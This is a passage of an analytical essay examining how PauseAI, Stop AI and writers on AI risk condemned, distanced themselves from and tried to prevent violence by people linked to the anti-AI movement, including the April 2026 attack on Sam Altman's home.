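The group ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear that Kirchner, the group's co-founder, would hurt them. The commenter also disliked the line telling Kirchner that, as far as the group knew, he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". They wanted him out of AI work permanently. The slogan was a bad mistake. The message to Kirchner is easier to defend, because a missing man who thinks he has already ruined his life has less reason to come home.

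PauseAI US did more to explain how little it had to do with Kirchner. It condemned violence and threats "categorically", called Stop AI a completely separate organisation, and pointed to their old disagreement about breaking the law. It also disclosed that it had held a joint protest outside OpenAI in February 2024 with No AGI, the name Kirchner used before Stop AI. Volunteering this awkward fact makes its denial of other ties easier to believe.

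### Wrong, useless or both?

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, the main campaign groups and many well-known writers on AI risk condemned it within days, though for different reasons. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) treats violence as wrong in itself. It says that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family, and that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". It doesn't discuss whether an attack could work. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos told The Philadelphia Inquirer that violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving".

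Stop AI's leaders described themselves as deeply committed to non-violence. After Kirchner disappeared, the group had written that it wished no harm on anyone, including AI developers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called the April attack horrible and contrasted it with "democratic change through democratic means". Both groups treat non-violence as a principle, though neither stated an argument for it.

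Mowshowitz rejected violence as immoral, illegal and ineffective, and put the moral reason first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focused on strategy, and asked people to object wherever they found the idea that high stakes make bad strategies good.

Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI, argued mainly that violence would be useless. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that some readers would nod if he said that people who fear extinction have morals, but others would be unconvinced, so he chose an answer he thought would work for everyone, "It would not work". He plainly doesn't want Altman hurt, though, since he wrote that Altman should have no fear of "fire in the night" and ended by hoping to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

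Ordinary forum users mostly debated whether violence works. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed research on protests, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones probably don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Someone replied that the research might be biased, because nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest succeeds.

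This exchange shows why ineffectiveness is a weak reason to condemn violence if a group gives no other. Setting fire to a family's home is wrong whether or not the evidence shows that it works, but anyone who relies only on ineffectiveness has to change their mind whenever the evidence changes. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die may also be willing to gamble on the remaining 20%.

But the practical argument can persuade people whom the moral one can't. A would-be attacker who believes that killing one person is right if it saves billions has already dismissed the moral objection, but he may still listen to evidence that the killing wouldn't save them. Yudkowsky addressed part of his essay to "impressionable young people" who see themselves as humanity's defenders, and his approach probably suits them best. Victims and the public need to hear the moral reason, because a statement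 that only calls an attack counterproductive could sound like disappointment with the results.

Yudkowsky's essay may also be too long for the people who most need it. LessWrong, the forum where he published it, lists it as a 20-minute read, and a commenter asked for a much shorter version that might calm someone considering violence. The commenter suggested explaining that only worldwide control of AI chips would be enough, so anything that doesn't move countries towards cooperation is counterproductive.

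### Which connections did they deny?

PauseAI said that Daniel Moreno-Gama had held no role, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. It also admitted that he had been on its chat server for two years, and said how many messages he had posted. Elmore added that the server was separate from the channels her own organisation uses. Investigators and reporters can check most of these claims, which makes them more useful than a general statement that a group has nothing to do with violence.

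Stop AI was less careful. In the post where it denied that he had been a member, it wrote that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism", according to Goldman. That may be true of its protests, but five months earlier the group had reported that one of its founders had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. It would have been more accurate to say that the group had kept to non-violence when that founder had not.

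PauseAI also nearly made a more serious mistake. After the attack, a moderator banned Moreno-Gama and began deleting his messages, as the group normally did when it banned someone. Colleagues stopped the deletion once they realised investigators might need the messages. Deleting them all would have destroyed the best evidence for PauseAI's own account and given its critics good reason to suspect a cover-up.

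### Pledges, placards and expulsions

PauseAI US asks volunteers to sign an agreement to be non-violent and obey the law. At its protests, organisers check placards and sometimes reject those with words or pictures, such as blood, that someone could mistake for a suggestion of violence. One volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. The international PauseAI includes property damage in its definition of violence, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told The Atlantic that its protests don't stop people from going to work.

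Stop AI allows much more. It has drawn on Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which describes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. It has also tolerated harsher language. City Journal, a hostile source, reports that Kirchner once said OpenAI's executives should be "charged with attempted murder of eight billion people", and describes the group's protests as full of references to death. PauseAI US would probably have rejected a placard with Kirchner's words.

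A pledge is poor evidence of what someone will do, as Kirchner's many promises show. It is more useful for settling arguments in advance. Elmore could tell Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter that blocking doors was against the rules, without debating whether a particular blockade was justified. New volunteers also learn from the pledge what kind of group they are joining.

Expulsion also has limits, because people may go on treating a prominent founder as a group's spokesman after it has expelled him. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter in 2025, but in April 2026 Mowshowitz criticised a statement by "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter". Reichstadter is well known for his own protests. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes a 30-day hunger strike that he began outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. It also reports that officers booked him into jail that December for allegedly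 defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Neither the hunger strike nor the alleged breach of the order was violent.

### What should a moderator do with a hint of violence?

On 3 December 2025, Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A person could write this about joining a march or about killing someone. PauseAI says its moderators flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and warned him, but it hasn't said which message.

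A warning is a reasonable response to a message like this one, but it only tells the writer what not to post. A moderator could also ask him privately what he meant. Someone who wanted to join a march will usually say so, while someone in trouble may be relieved that anybody asked. It would also help to keep a copy of the message, read his other posts and ask another moderator's opinion, since one person can easily overreact or dismiss a worry.

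Stop AI's forum had an even clearer opportunity when Moreno-Gama introduced himself and then asked whether talk of violence would get him banned. The answer kept such talk off the forum, but someone who asks that question may be thinking about violence, and Stop AI doesn't report that anyone asked him why he wanted to know.

Each group saw only part of the evidence. PauseAI had seen an ambiguous message, Stop AI had been asked an odd question, and the hosts of a podcast had heard him talk about "Luigi-ing" chief executives. Anyone who knew of all three would have had much more reason to worry. Campaign groups could agree to tell one another about people who raise the subject of violence, although PauseAI US had refused to work with Stop AI since its foundation. Any such agreement would need strict limits, because a shared list could easily be used to blacklist people who are merely awkward.

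Moderators should call the police if someone names a victim, mentions getting a weapon, describes a plan or says goodbye. They shouldn't call about every angry post, just as police shouldn't investigate every angry critic. A pattern of behavior can matter as much as a threat. Kirchner's colleagues knew of no specific threat when they called the second time, but he had allegedly attacked someone, given up on non-violence and vanished. If a person seems distressed but not dangerous, a relative or a doctor may be able to help more than an officer.

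### Why distance matters

Violence wrongs more people than the executive an attacker has in mind. Staff at OpenAI spent part of a day in a locked-down office, wondering whether a man whose photograph they had just received was on his way. A clear statement against violence from the movement can't undo that fear, but without one, staff would have to guess whether the protesters outside want them hurt.

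Activists are also at risk. Hall, an opponent of AI, is the only person reported injured in either the Kirchner case or the attack on Altman's home. In a small group that shares houses and spends every day together, members are the easiest people for an angry colleague to reach. The authorities may also treat members with suspicion. IFP (2026) reports that a US counterterrorism strategy published in May named left-wing extremists as one of its top three priorities, and officials could easily put opponents of AI companies in that category.

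Movements also need the public's trust. Voters who associate a treaty on AI with firebombs will be slower to support it, and politicians slower to meet the people asking for it. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. When she landed, reporters were asking her about a man she had never worked with. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared".

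Campaigners need a working relationship with AI companies too, even if they want to shut them down. Stop AI's warning was useful only because the companies' security teams took it seriously. PauseAI US consults the authorities and the site's security staff before it protests. An employee who privately shares a group's fears will also find it much easier to talk to the group if its members have never frightened her colleagues.

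### Does disavowal accept a false association?

If a group condemns every violent act by a stranger, it may start to look responsible for all of them. Mowshowitz complains that critics set impossible standards, attacking people who had nothing to do with a crime for not condemning it loudly enough or in exactly the right way. Condemnation also can't satisfy someone who has already decided it will be insincere. After the attack, an X user who had once posted that he lies all the time for fun wrote that he assumed Yudkowsky and his friends loved it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that they definitely hated it.

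Some of the extremists might not be real. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors the AI industry, connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, the sister organisation of a political committee that the AI industry funds. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If Lorenz and Johnston are right, campaigners who condemned John Doomer as an embarrassing ally would have helped to link their own movement with violence, which was apparently the account's purpose. They would do better to find out who runs such an account and say so.

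But admirers of violence also make the association. In July 2026, a commenter on Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) urged readers to pay Moreno-Gama's legal bills to "send a message", and recommended that non-violent readers donate to Stop AI and PauseAI instead. He was presenting the two groups as the non-violent part of a movement that also includes firebombers. Another user replied that political violence is evil, but the groups themselves are in the best position to reject that description, and they would have to do so publicly.

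A sensible rule would be for a group to condemn an attack once, promptly and in full, when the attacker has had some contact with the group or has invoked its cause. The group can then refer anyone who asks to that statement, and doesn't owe each accuser a new one.

### Does exclusion make a dangerous person more isolated?

Excluding someone can cut him off from the people best placed to calm him down. Before the assault, one activist used to tell Kirchner to take a breath and tone things down. She sympathised with him because she had become severely depressed as a young woman, when people ignored her protests against nuclear weapons. Stop AI was at the centre of Kirchner's life, and within a week of the assault he had lost his place in it and disappeared.

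His colleagues could hardly have kept him, though. Hall couldn't safely run meetings with a man who had allegedly just beaten him, and an activist group that overlooks an assault has no credible commitment to non-violence. They kept talking to him for most of that week, and afterwards friends said they were looking for him every day. A group can remove someone from its meetings, accounts and chat server and still have one person he trusts keep phoning him.

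Online forums make this harder, because the moderators have usually never met the person they ban. Letting him stay and talk about violence would be worse, since he might find an audience or persuade someone else. Sending a private message with the ban takes little effort, though nobody knows whether one would have made any difference to Moreno-Gama or Kirchner. Volunteers who try to dissuade someone from violence also need to recognise when he needs more help than they can give.

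### Who speaks for frightened people?

If respectable groups went quiet about AI after each attack, people who fear it would hear mainly from those who approve of violence. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that engaging with groups opposed to AI is better than dismissing them as technophobes. He pointed out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. PauseAI argues that the alternative to a peaceful movement is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, said that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

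This is plausible, but any campaign group would say the same about its own value, and Moreno-Gama attacked Altman's home after finding both groups. They offered peaceful things to do, but either he didn't want to do them or nobody personally invited him.

A group can condemn an attack without making its case for a pause in the same statement. PauseAI spent much of its April statement explaining why it exists and accusing commentators of exploiting the attack. Readers worried about Altman's family had to get through a good deal of campaigning, and sceptical readers could suspect that the sympathy was there to introduce it. The group could have published the condemnation and the facts about the suspect on the first day, and the argument for its work a week later.

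Stop AI's change of message after Kirchner disappeared may help frightened people more than any disavowal. Hall told The Atlantic that he wanted the group to offer people more hope instead of only frightening them, although he finds the truth frightening himself. He and others had already been uncomfortable with the gloomier messages Kirchner preferred, and he thought their disagreement had left Kirchner feeling betrayed. Hall's ideas included a global general strike. Stop AI seems unlikely to organise one, but planning a strike gives people a reason to meet, recruit others and think about next year.

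### How much should anyone expect?

Yudkowsky thinks leaders have some responsibility to ask their supporters to behave, and that this is about as much as anyone can reasonably demand of a civic movement. With so many people listening, some will be mentally ill, and no leader can stop all of them. Covarrubias wants the movement to go further and work constantly to prevent radicalisation.

Covarrubias has the better view. Yudkowsky is right that nobody should judge a movement by whether it stops every attack, but we can still ask whether it did everything it sensibly could. By that standard, the movement has condemned violence enough. Louder statements would add little, and few people who already reject violence need to hear them. The movement has done less well at prevention, where its members have mostly improvised. Stop AI had to work out whom to warn while Kirchner was missing, and during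 a criminal investigation, PauseAI discovered a flaw in its procedure for banning people.

Most of the remedies are cheap. Each group could name one person for members to contact when they are worried about someone, write down when that person should call the police, and keep current contact details for the companies' security teams. Small volunteer groups may struggle to do even this, so larger, richer organisations in the movement could pay for training.

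Even excellent prevention would reach only people who have some contact with the movement. The most alarming reaction Mowshowitz saw to the attack on Altman's home was on Instagram, where people with no apparent interest in AI safety cheered it on. He predicts that over the next several years, most concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with existential risk. Whoever shot at Ron Gibson's house may never have heard of PauseAI, in which case the moderators on its server could not have warned the shooter.
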